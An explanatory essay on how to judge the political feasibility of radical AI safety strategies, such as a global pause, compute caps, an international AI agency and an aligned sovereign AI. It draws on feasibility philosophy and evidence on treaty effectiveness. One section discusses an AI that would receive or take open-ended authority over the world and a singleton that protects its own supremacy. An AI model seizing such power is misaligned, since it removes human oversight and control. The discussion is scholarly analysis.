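# Judging the Political Feasibility of Radical AI Safety Strategies

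## Which radical AI safety strategies have been proposed?

Some proposed responses to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need political change on a scale governments have seldom managed. Researchers and campaigners have called for a worldwide halt to developing more capable systems, legal caps on computing power, and an international agency with real powers over AI laboratories. Theorists have also discussed handing authority to an AI system that people could trust to use it well. Judging the political feasibility of such a proposal means estimating how likely given actors would be to achieve and sustain the outcome if they tried, which is a separate question from whether they should try.

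### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applies the term to models that have the largest training compute so far and may pose significant risks to national security. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps performed by a chip. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training its successor GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

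*Superintelligence* means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the aims people intend for it. Alignment is hard partly because a model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights, rather than from rules developers write by hand. Inspecting those weights is not a reliable way to predict how the system will act in a new situation.

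A *treaty* is a written agreement that binds states under international law. After signing, a treaty usually still needs *ratification*, the step by which a state formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. Its obligations begin at *entry into force*. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, and it entered into force only in 1994. *Verification* is how the parties check that the others comply, with methods ranging from satellite photographs to on-site inspections. A *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If 60 of 100 comparable signed treaties entered into force, the base rate for the next one would be 60 per cent, before anyone considered its particulars.

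### A global pause

A global pause is an internationally agreed halt to the development of more capable AI, either for a set time or until certain conditions hold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for a similar measure, a ban on developing superintelligence that would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named signatories as different as Hinton, an AI pioneer, and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the number of signatories later passed 71,000. Signing takes little effort, though, and the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or decide whether its conditions have been met.

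A pause has to cover every country that could continue developing advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without wider enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. The paper calls for a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be and five years might not be enough.

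Less thought has gone into how a halt would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the main arms-control treaties and several environmental ones and found that none has specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied state may leave. Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming development. Without such a clause, a government that joins agrees to stop development without knowing for how long.

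*Pacing* is a less demanding strategy, which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, states in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

### A compute cap

A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute that a developer may use for an AI system, or may hold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a draft treaty centred on such a limit, with whistleblower protections and a commitment to avoid an AI arms race. States would accept the cap and impose it through domestic law, but it would affect few firms. Belfield expects that governance of frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the nuclear-related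 goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A cap needs no end date because, as Finke points out, the parties can raise it in steps, and a high enough cap has the same effect as no cap.

A compute cap also doesn't stop progress entirely, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. A full halt would therefore require restricting research as well as compute.

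### An international AI agency

An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body with the power to set rules for, inspect, or carry out advanced AI development. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Proposals vary, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a survey by Maas and Villalobos that distinguished seven institutional models in the literature.

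As an inspectorate, the agency would monitor states and companies. In Belfield's version, it would check whether national rules for frontier AI meet common safeguards, and later audit and inspect data centres. States would have an incentive to comply because a companion pact would bar those without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips.

A licensing body would go further, because developers would need its permission before starting a large training run. Belfield sketches how national regulators could introduce licensing in steps, first requiring notice of a run, then a structured argument that the run is safe, and then prior approval, as regulators already do for rocket launches. Accepting an international licensing body would mean a state no longer decides which runs go ahead, a larger concession than the secrecy it gives up by admitting inspectors.

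A joint laboratory would do the frontier work for its members. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would gather frontier training runs into secured facilities and seek agreements with adversaries only in its last phase. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites earlier proposals, including a Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. The leading companies would lose more from a joint laboratory than from any other form of agency, since it would take over their core activity.

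All these bodies would be permanent, and Belfield allows years or decades to build them. Critics reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) doubt that institutions developing at that pace can keep up with AI, and point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals also depend on tools that do not yet exist in a suitable form, such as reliable on-chip metering of compute.

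### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed text joins a pause, a cap and an inspectorate in one instrument. Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses its fifteen articles. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs it day to day. The main numerical limits are these:

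| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of models that predate the agreement | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Holding chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

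The top limit is lower than the amount of computation developers were already using in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, which are data-centre chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak rate in low-precision arithmetic, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unmonitored owner would therefore need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

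Each state would have 120 days from entry into force to locate its larger clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities. The article presents this schedule with more confidence than the appendix, where the timetable has authorities registering clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and states outside the agreement normally could not buy any. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips in monitored facilities were doing. If the technical body could not be sure what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

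The research limits cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, the two leading powers would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which makes this conceivable. But in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version, Scher (2025) called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, does not settle where the boundary of forbidden research should lie.

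Enforcement begins with requests for clarification and inspections at short notice. An inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own soil, and each would have to rely on its own intelligence services. Sanctions and visa bans come next. As a last resort, any party could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of a state that was developing superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined, and the other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. The agreement has no end date. A state may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

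The paper concedes that the political will for this does not exist and sketches one possible path in six stages. The path begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration and shared monitoring, followed by confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries then negotiate binding limits and test the verification methods. The full agreement comes only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover work on alignment and, eventually, building superintelligence safely.

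The draft restricts training but leaves people free to run existing models, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That assumption has become less plausible. A year later, Amodei reported that progress had sped up mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that if existing models are dangerous to run, governments must also monitor how people use them, even on small clusters. The parties would therefore have to do more under the plan the longer it is delayed.

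### An aligned sovereign system

The remaining family of strategies relies on building a very capable AI that shares human aims, rather than on restraint. The AI would receive, or take, authority to act on its own across the world. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes three types of AI. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives.

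These types differ more in how much say people keep once the system is running than in what it could ultimately do. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that the line between genie and sovereign is fine and that each type could more or less emulate the others. It also notes that an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own initiative would count as a sovereign. The proposal is therefore radical because of how broad a mandate it gives the AI.

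In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But if it goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, without the usual correctives such as emigration or competition from better-run states. A singleton might also be perpetually stable, so creating one could be irreversible.

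The plan needs different people's consent depending on how the system comes to power. If governments hand over authority, each of them must first believe that the alignment problem is solved, and must accept a superior. If a developer builds the system and lets it act, nobody else has to agree beforehand, and the political question is whether rivals would notice in time and try to stop it. Scher and colleagues suggest that, on the present course, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence.

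### What makes these strategies radical

All four families of strategy need the consent of many parties, unless someone imposes a sovereign system by surprise. The MIRI draft cannot work without both the United States and China, and it predicts that the other permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if membership serves their interests. Taiwan is especially difficult to include. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, but Taiwan's disputed status would probably require a side arrangement like the one under which it admits nuclear inspectors. Domestic legislatures would also have to consent. An allied joint laboratory could start with fewer signatories, but it would leave China out.

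The interests at stake are very large. Scher compares the market for CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals phased out by the 1987 Montreal Protocol, with Nvidia. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time of the treaty, and Nvidia's stock market value was $4 trillion in 2025. This ratio of 400 overstates the gap because it compares a market's size with one company's share value, and Scher's own rough guess is an industry some thirty times larger. States also have interests at stake, since the draft would have the United States give up its technological lead and a sovereign system would end every government's supremacy.

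The proposed strategies lack close precedents, although many of their parts have one. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships. Scher acknowledges that the comparison with nuclear arms control is imperfect, because governments own nuclear weapons while companies build AI, the capabilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous, and the world does not yet agree that it is dangerous. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The nearest precedents for a sovereign system are remote. Bostrom calls the League of Nations and the United Nations the most ambitious attempts at limited world government, and both grew out of world wars.

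### Why a strategist needs a method

These plans compete for the same money, people and political attention. Some groundwork would serve several of them. Tracking chips, for example, would help with a pause, a cap or an inspectorate. But few people can do such work. In August 2025 Scher counted three big papers on verifying what AI chips are doing, one of them his own. Some plans are also incompatible. A pause would forbid the frontier research that a joint laboratory is meant to conduct and a sovereign system requires, so persuading a minister to back a pause probably makes the other two harder to achieve, and vice versa. A funder who must choose between them needs to know how likely each is to happen, and its advocates' conviction is poor evidence of that. The estimate has to come from tests that apply equally to every plan, including the one the funder prefers.

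## What does it mean for a strategy to be politically feasible?

Critics often dismiss an ambitious proposal as infeasible without explaining what they mean. Political philosophers have offered several definitions of feasibility since the mid-2000s, mostly in debates about justice, and the same proposal can be feasible under some definitions and infeasible under others. A good test case is a ten-year global pause, in which every state able to train frontier AI stops developing more capable systems by the end of 2029 and keeps the halt in place until the end of 2039.

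### Feasibility as possibility

On the most permissive account, a strategy is feasible if it breaks no law of logic or nature. A pause in AI training qualifies, since developers can leave their chips idle. A treaty promising the United States and China each a lead over the other would be infeasible because it contradicts itself.

The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith (2011) points out that nearly everything political philosophers suggest would pass such a lenient test, from anarchism and communism to the various utopias. The test doesn't distinguish a negotiated pause from a plan in which every AI company dissolves itself next week. In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) give the example of a person with no medical knowledge who attempts brain surgery. The person could succeed by luck, but nobody would call success feasible.

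### Success if the actor tries

Another definition would require the outcome to be likely. Brennan and Southwood reject this too, with the example of a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Going is still feasible, because nothing prevents him. They suggest defining feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". By this definition, a pause does not become infeasible merely because the American and Chinese leaders do not intend to try one.

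The definition requires an agent who can try to carry out the strategy. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not crowds without a shared way of making decisions. For example, a fruit-pickers' union can harvest a vineyard before the grapes spoil, but a lone picker can't, and neither can an unorganised group if most of its members refuse to help. The "we" in "we could pause AI if we wanted to" therefore doesn't refer to any agent who could try. Even the United States and China together are not yet an agent, because they have no joint procedure for making decisions about AI. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would give them one, but only after the agreement existed.

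### A binary test and a scalar test

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, distinguish two tests of feasibility, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible for an agent in a given context if bringing it about would not violate any hard constraint. Under the scalar test, one outcome is more feasible than another if the agent pursuing it would be more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints and assuming each agent tries.

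Lawford-Smith defines the two ideas formally. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A), the probability of O given A, is above zero. Its scalar feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that makes O most likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the American government has three options for starting a global pause: a presidential speech, with a 0.1 per cent chance of success; a unilateral halt, with a 1 per cent chance; and an offer to China of a mutual, inspected halt, with a 5 per cent chance. The scalar feasibility of starting a pause is then 5 per cent for the American government.

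Hard constraints determine whether a strategy passes the binary test. Some are timeless, such as the laws of logic and physics. Lawford-Smith adds time-sensitive ones, which nobody can overcome by the date in question but which may disappear later. For example, the size of the available workforce can limit a construction project. A pause that began next month and relied on AI chips to meter their own use would violate a time-sensitive hard constraint, because suitable metering doesn't exist yet. The same plan for 2035 might not violate that constraint.

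Soft constraints make success less likely without ruling it out. They include economic, institutional and cultural conditions, and the motivation of everyone except the agent. For an American administration seeking a pause, they would include investors' stakes in AI companies, resistance in Congress and, above all, China's willingness. The administration's own reluctance would not count, because the test assumes that it tries to achieve a pause.

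Feasibility depends on who is acting. In Lawford-Smith's example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Kim would have to let them leave. Likewise, halting American training runs may be quite feasible for the US government but barely feasible for Brazil's.

### Starting a pause and keeping it going

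Philosophers distinguish an outcome's *accessibility*, whether it can be reached, from its *stability*, whether it would last. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, calls a social arrangement stable to the extent that, once established, it is likely to remain. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, denies that stability is part of the definition of feasibility. He notes that it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, even though a nudge will knock it over. The dispute matters little if a proposal states how long the outcome must last, as Lawford-Smith thinks political recommendations do, at least implicitly. For example, if the proposal is for a ten-year pause, a pause that collapsed in its third year would not achieve it under either definition.

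Having to last for years can greatly reduce a pause's chance of success. If the parties had a 10 per cent chance of abandoning the pause each year, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With a 5 per cent chance of starting a pause, the chance of completing a ten-year one would be less than 2 per cent. The United States also holds at least two presidential elections in any ten-year period, so later administrations would have to keep a commitment they did not make.

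Some outcomes can't be achieved today but would become feasible after earlier steps. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class. The staged path in the MIRI draft follows a similar logic. But Lawford-Smith warns against counting every imaginable chain of steps. The world would reach carbon neutrality if every country took actions available to it now, but calling carbon neutrality feasible for that reason ignores the problem of collective action. An American government can fund research on verification by itself, but it needs China's agreement to establish shared monitoring, so a claim that the later pause is feasible has to account for the chance that China agrees.

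### What if the actor will not try?

Wiens objects that assuming that actors will try can hide the main obstacle. He cites a former Indian civil servant, Prodipto Ghosh, who said that India could not feasibly do more about climate change than make voluntary reductions, because of the severe constraints on growth. Wiens reads this as a judgement about what the Indian government was willing to do. Unwillingness need not be selfish, since even well-meaning actors may hold back when the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate. Wiens suggests that international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. A government could likewise favour a pause but never propose one because it feared that a rival would keep training in secret.

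Lawford-Smith leaves the agent's own motivation out of feasibility because, if refusing to act made an action infeasible, people and governments could escape any duty by refusing. Gilabert partly agrees with Wiens. On Gilabert's account, an agent must be able to decide to act and keep to that decision while acting, as well as succeed once it acts. Workers may find it harder to start a strike than to win the pay rise afterwards. Similarly, a coalition government that would fall on the day it proposed a pause can't sustain the attempt, which limits what is feasible for it on Gilabert's account.

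The disagreement partly reflects different uses of the word "feasible". *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) distinguishes using it to assign blame from using it to predict what will happen. To decide whether voters deserve blame for keeping the death penalty, we ask what they could do if they tried. Campaigners against the death penalty must predict what voters will do, and if an argument about cost will persuade more of them than one about human dignity, it would be irresponsible to ignore that. A funder of AI policy also needs a prediction. If the American government had a 10 per cent chance of making the offer to China, and nothing else could produce a pause, the 2 per cent above would fall to roughly 1 in 600. It helps to report the chance of an attempt separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds, because lobbying can raise the first, while better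 monitoring tools mainly raise the second.

Southwood later rejected the conditional account he had proposed with Brennan, along with its main rivals. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022), he argues that talk of feasibility serves to settle which options deserve deliberation. On this view, calling a pause infeasible keeps it off the minister's agenda. Officials often use the word this way, but Carey replies that people also use degrees of feasibility to choose among options already under discussion. A minister comparing a pause with a compute cap needs to know how feasible each one is.

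### Can degrees of feasibility rule anything out?

Strictly speaking, only the binary test excludes anything, and Lawford-Smith concedes that it is unlikely to exclude much. Yet politicians use "not feasible" to reject proposals outright. Wiens quotes Goodluck Jonathan, then president of Nigeria, as saying that 2017 was not a feasible start date for an Africa-wide free-trade regime. Jonathan meant that conditions weren't ready, not that free trade would violate a law of nature.

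Wiens therefore treats every limit as part of a single resource budget. Economists draw a *production possibility frontier* around the combinations of goods that an economy could produce with its labour, capital and technology. Wiens adds institutional capacity and motivation to the inputs. An outcome lies beyond the frontier if a society could not achieve it with the resources it has, or with any it could obtain by converting and investing them. For the pause, the question is whether governments have, or could build by 2029, enough inspectors, monitoring tools and political will. The same budget also has to cover everything else they attempt. Hamlin uses the term *co-feasibility* because two actions can each be feasible alone but impossible together.

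In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva (2019) replies that absolute limits on money or institutions are hard constraints, which exist alongside soft ones. Resources also differ by agent. American senators can change health policy by voting, which takes far less time and money than volunteers would need to persuade them. Silva would assess each outcome separately, then ask which combinations an agent has the resources to achieve. This order suits AI strategies, because an analyst can estimate the chances of a pause before knowing what else governments will attempt. But Wiens's budget accounts for competition between campaigns, such as two that depend on the same few verification experts, which separate estimates leave out.

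A simpler way to rule a strategy out is to set a probability threshold and call anything below, say, 5 per cent infeasible. Gilabert advises against this because options on the same side of the threshold would then look equally good or bad. He imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack on the first try. You should still draw, even though the chance is only 1 in 52, just under 2 per cent. A fixed threshold also encourages people to treat the unlikely as impossible. How low a probability is too low depends on the stakes and the alternatives, which a definition of feasibility can't determine.

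### What "infeasible" leaves unsaid

Whether a strategy counts as feasible also depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Someone who calls a ten-year pause infeasible may be taking today's leaders, public opinion and monitoring tools as given. Someone who calls it feasible may hold fixed only deeper facts, such as human psychology and the rivalry of states, and let opinion and technology change. Both can be right, because they are making different claims. A diplomat preparing an offer for next spring has to work with the present leaders. A foundation funding ten years of public education about AI doesn't have to take public opinion as given, since the program is meant to change it. If no single set of facts suits every decision, a critic who calls the pause infeasible without saying which facts are held fixed has given neither of them a reason to drop it. Advocates can also choose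 the facts that produce the answer they want, so they should write down which facts they are holding fixed before giving an estimate.

Defenders of bold proposals often reply that people once thought the abolition of slavery and votes for women infeasible, and both happened. Lawford-Smith opens her 2012 paper by inferring from the abolition of slavery that emancipation was feasible. Southwood and Wiens (2016), in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"*, call this a bad argument because an outcome can come about by a fluke, and a feasible outcome must not depend on one. So a single treaty that succeeded against the odds is weak evidence that a pause is feasible. A run of similar successes would be harder to attribute to luck.

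### Three questions from climate policy

Climate policy researchers have turned these definitions into a working procedure. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp (2020) applied three questions from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith to the goal of keeping global warming below 1.5°C.

"Feasibility of what?" breaks a goal into actions. For the 1.5°C target, these include phasing out coal power and expanding renewable energy. A pause in AI development would similarly require registering chips, stopping large training runs, restricting some research and inspecting data centres. The weakest of these actions may determine whether the pause succeeds, and governments that attempt all of them at once may have too little political capital for each.

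The question "Feasible when and where?" concerns context. Over 50 countries, cities and states joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2017 and pledged to phase out coal power. Jewell and Cherp report that the pledges covered less than 1 per cent of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. Most members were rich, had ageing plants and generated less than a fifth of their electricity from coal. China had almost half of the world's coal power, and its plants averaged 12 years old and supplied about 70 per cent of its electricity. Support for a pause could follow the same pattern. States without a frontier AI industry would give up little by joining, so fifty of their signatures would be weak evidence of whether the United States or China would join.

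The question "Feasible for whom?" is about which actors could bear a strategy's costs. Germany, despite its large coal sector, negotiated a phase-out and committed more than €40 billion to compensate affected communities. Poorer or less stable governments usually have less capacity to do this. Countries that introduced nuclear power typically had economies larger than $50 billion, but Pakistan, spurred by India's nuclear bomb programme, built a plant when its economy was $13 billion. Economy size is therefore a soft constraint, which a strong enough motive occasionally overcomes. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) compares such cases using *feasibility spaces*, which map past actions by difficulty and context.

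Lawford-Smith would object to the emphasis on how burdensome a strategy is. She argues that a husband who spends all his time and money staging his wife's favourite opera does something very hard but feasible for him. Betting everything on black at a casino is easy, but it fails slightly more than half the time. She is right that effort alone doesn't make an action less likely to work. But burdens on voters, companies and other governments give them reasons to resist, which makes those burdens soft constraints even on her definition. Burdens on the actor itself affect whether it tries and whether it keeps trying over many years.

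### How to state a feasibility claim

A claim can be checked later only if it specifies an actor, an action, an outcome, a date and the conditions it assumes. The general form is "If this actor takes this action, this outcome will occur by this date with probability p, provided that these conditions hold."

| Entry | Example for the ten-year pause |
|---|---|
| Actor | The President of the United States |
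| Action | Offers China a mutual, inspected halt to frontier training in 2027 and pursues it for the rest of the term |
| Outcome | A halt observed by every state able to train frontier AI, without a break, for ten years |
| Date | In force by 31 December 2029 |
| Assumed conditions | No AI disaster before the halt begins; no war between the United States and China |

Changing one entry in the table produces a different claim with its own probability. If the actor is a campaign group with fifty staff, the President's reluctance becomes an obstacle the group must overcome, whereas the original claim assumes there is no such reluctance. Removing the date makes the claim much easier to defend but nearly useless to a funder. Jewell and Cherp expected renewables, nuclear power and coal phase-outs to become feasible at the required scale in most countries eventually, but almost certainly too late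 to avoid overshooting 1.5°C.

The assumed conditions have probabilities too. Suppose an advocate estimates a 30 per cent chance of a pause if an AI disaster comes first, and the chance of such a disaster is 5 per cent. That route adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall chance of a pause.

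## How often are sweeping international agreements made, and do they work?

A funder who wants to estimate the probability of a ten-year pause can start with how often states have made agreements that ambitious. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, but most cover routine matters such as air routes and double taxation. How often the ambitious ones succeed depends on what counts as success, because powerful states may never join a treaty that negotiators have agreed on, and a treaty that every state joins may change very little.

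### What treaties have changed

Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, spent ten years leading a review of the evidence on whether treaties work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman describes how his team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. His co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

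The studies covered six policy fields: security, human rights, humanitarian relief, the environment, the sea, and trade and finance. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only the trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including a rise in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. The convention's results should be treated with caution, though, because every UN member except the United States has joined it, which leaves researchers almost no non-members for comparison.

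Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design feature associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country can answer a partner's cheating by raising its own tariffs. This evidence therefore offers little support for an AI agency that could inspect data centres but not penalise anyone.

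Studies that measured from a treaty's signing found larger effects than those that measured from its ratification, and studies that measured from its entry into force found none. Hoffman's team infers that negotiation itself may change how governments behave, by bringing officials together and attracting press attention. But governments may also sign once they have already decided to change, in which case the improvement would have come anyway.

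The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the Soviet-American arms agreements, the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Among the treaties it covered, those negotiated in small forums tended to do better than those from large ones. Poirier says the more successful forums had fewer than about five countries. Some fields have few rigorous studies, so the lack of a measurable effect doesn't prove that a treaty had none.

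### Why good compliance can mean little

States mostly obey the treaties they join. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, concluded that enforcement mattered little. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unforeseen change, and recommended technical help and transparency rather than punishment.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance was high but reject the conclusion drawn from it. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by three-quarters. She attends concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, hears few mistakes in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked the possibility that her district's orchestras chose easier pieces.

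Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms was shallow because it froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at a time when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Even perfect compliance with either would have done little to restrain the arms race.

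Deeper treaties need stronger penalties, which Downs and colleagues illustrate with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff. Both would gain from a mutual cut, but each would gain more in the short term by keeping its tariff high while the other cut. The threat that the other country will return to high tariffs deters cheating. In their example, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, but the reasoning also applies to an AI pause, which would require the leading states to give up far more than most treaties have.

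The history of trade fits the model. When governments tightened the rules in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they also made retaliation against violators almost automatic. They had authorised it only once under the previous system. The Washington Naval Treaty, which Downs and colleagues describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement, also had the most trouble with compliance. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

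Nuclear arms control offers counterexamples. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START cut warheads by about 40 per cent. Both had little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts may have departed less from what Moscow would have done anyway. This explains START better than the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

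The Montreal Protocol on ozone shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries go beyond what they would have done anyway. Countries have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties. But Downs and colleagues cite research from 1994 concluding that the protocol mainly wrote down cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. That research was too early to cover the stricter limits that came later.

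### Do treaties change states or select them?

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can also overstate the treaty's effect, because many members might have followed its rules anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of members follow a rule and 50 per cent of non-members do. If 85 per cent of members would have followed it without joining, the treaty raised compliance among them by five percentage points, not the 40 that the comparison suggests.

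Political scientists have debated whether treaties change what governments do by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted the obligation were more likely to keep such payments free. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that these governments differed from the rest in ways that also made them likely to comply, some of which researchers cannot observe directly. After adjusting for these differences with a statistical model, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

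Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a costly treaty commitment may both discourage insincere governments from joining and make it harder for those that join to change course. They criticised von Stein's model for its strong assumptions about how the unobserved factors are distributed, and calculated that selection bias accounts for little of the gap between the two estimates. Neither side can observe the same government both inside and outside the treaty, so the estimated size of the effect still depends on the model.

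The same difficulty arises in public health. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* points out that evidence for tobacco control policies doesn't show that the treaty recommending them works. Governments might have adopted the policies without it. A global AI pause could likewise have near-perfect compliance but almost no effect if most of the states that joined had no frontier AI industry.

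### Twelve ambitious regimes

The table below lists twelve attempts to restrict weapons, industries or national control over a shared problem. For global treaties, the main powers are the United States, China and Russia (or the Soviet Union). For the two agreements with limited membership, they are the states each was meant to bind. Dates of first proposal are approximate because most ideas circulated before a government or campaign took them up.

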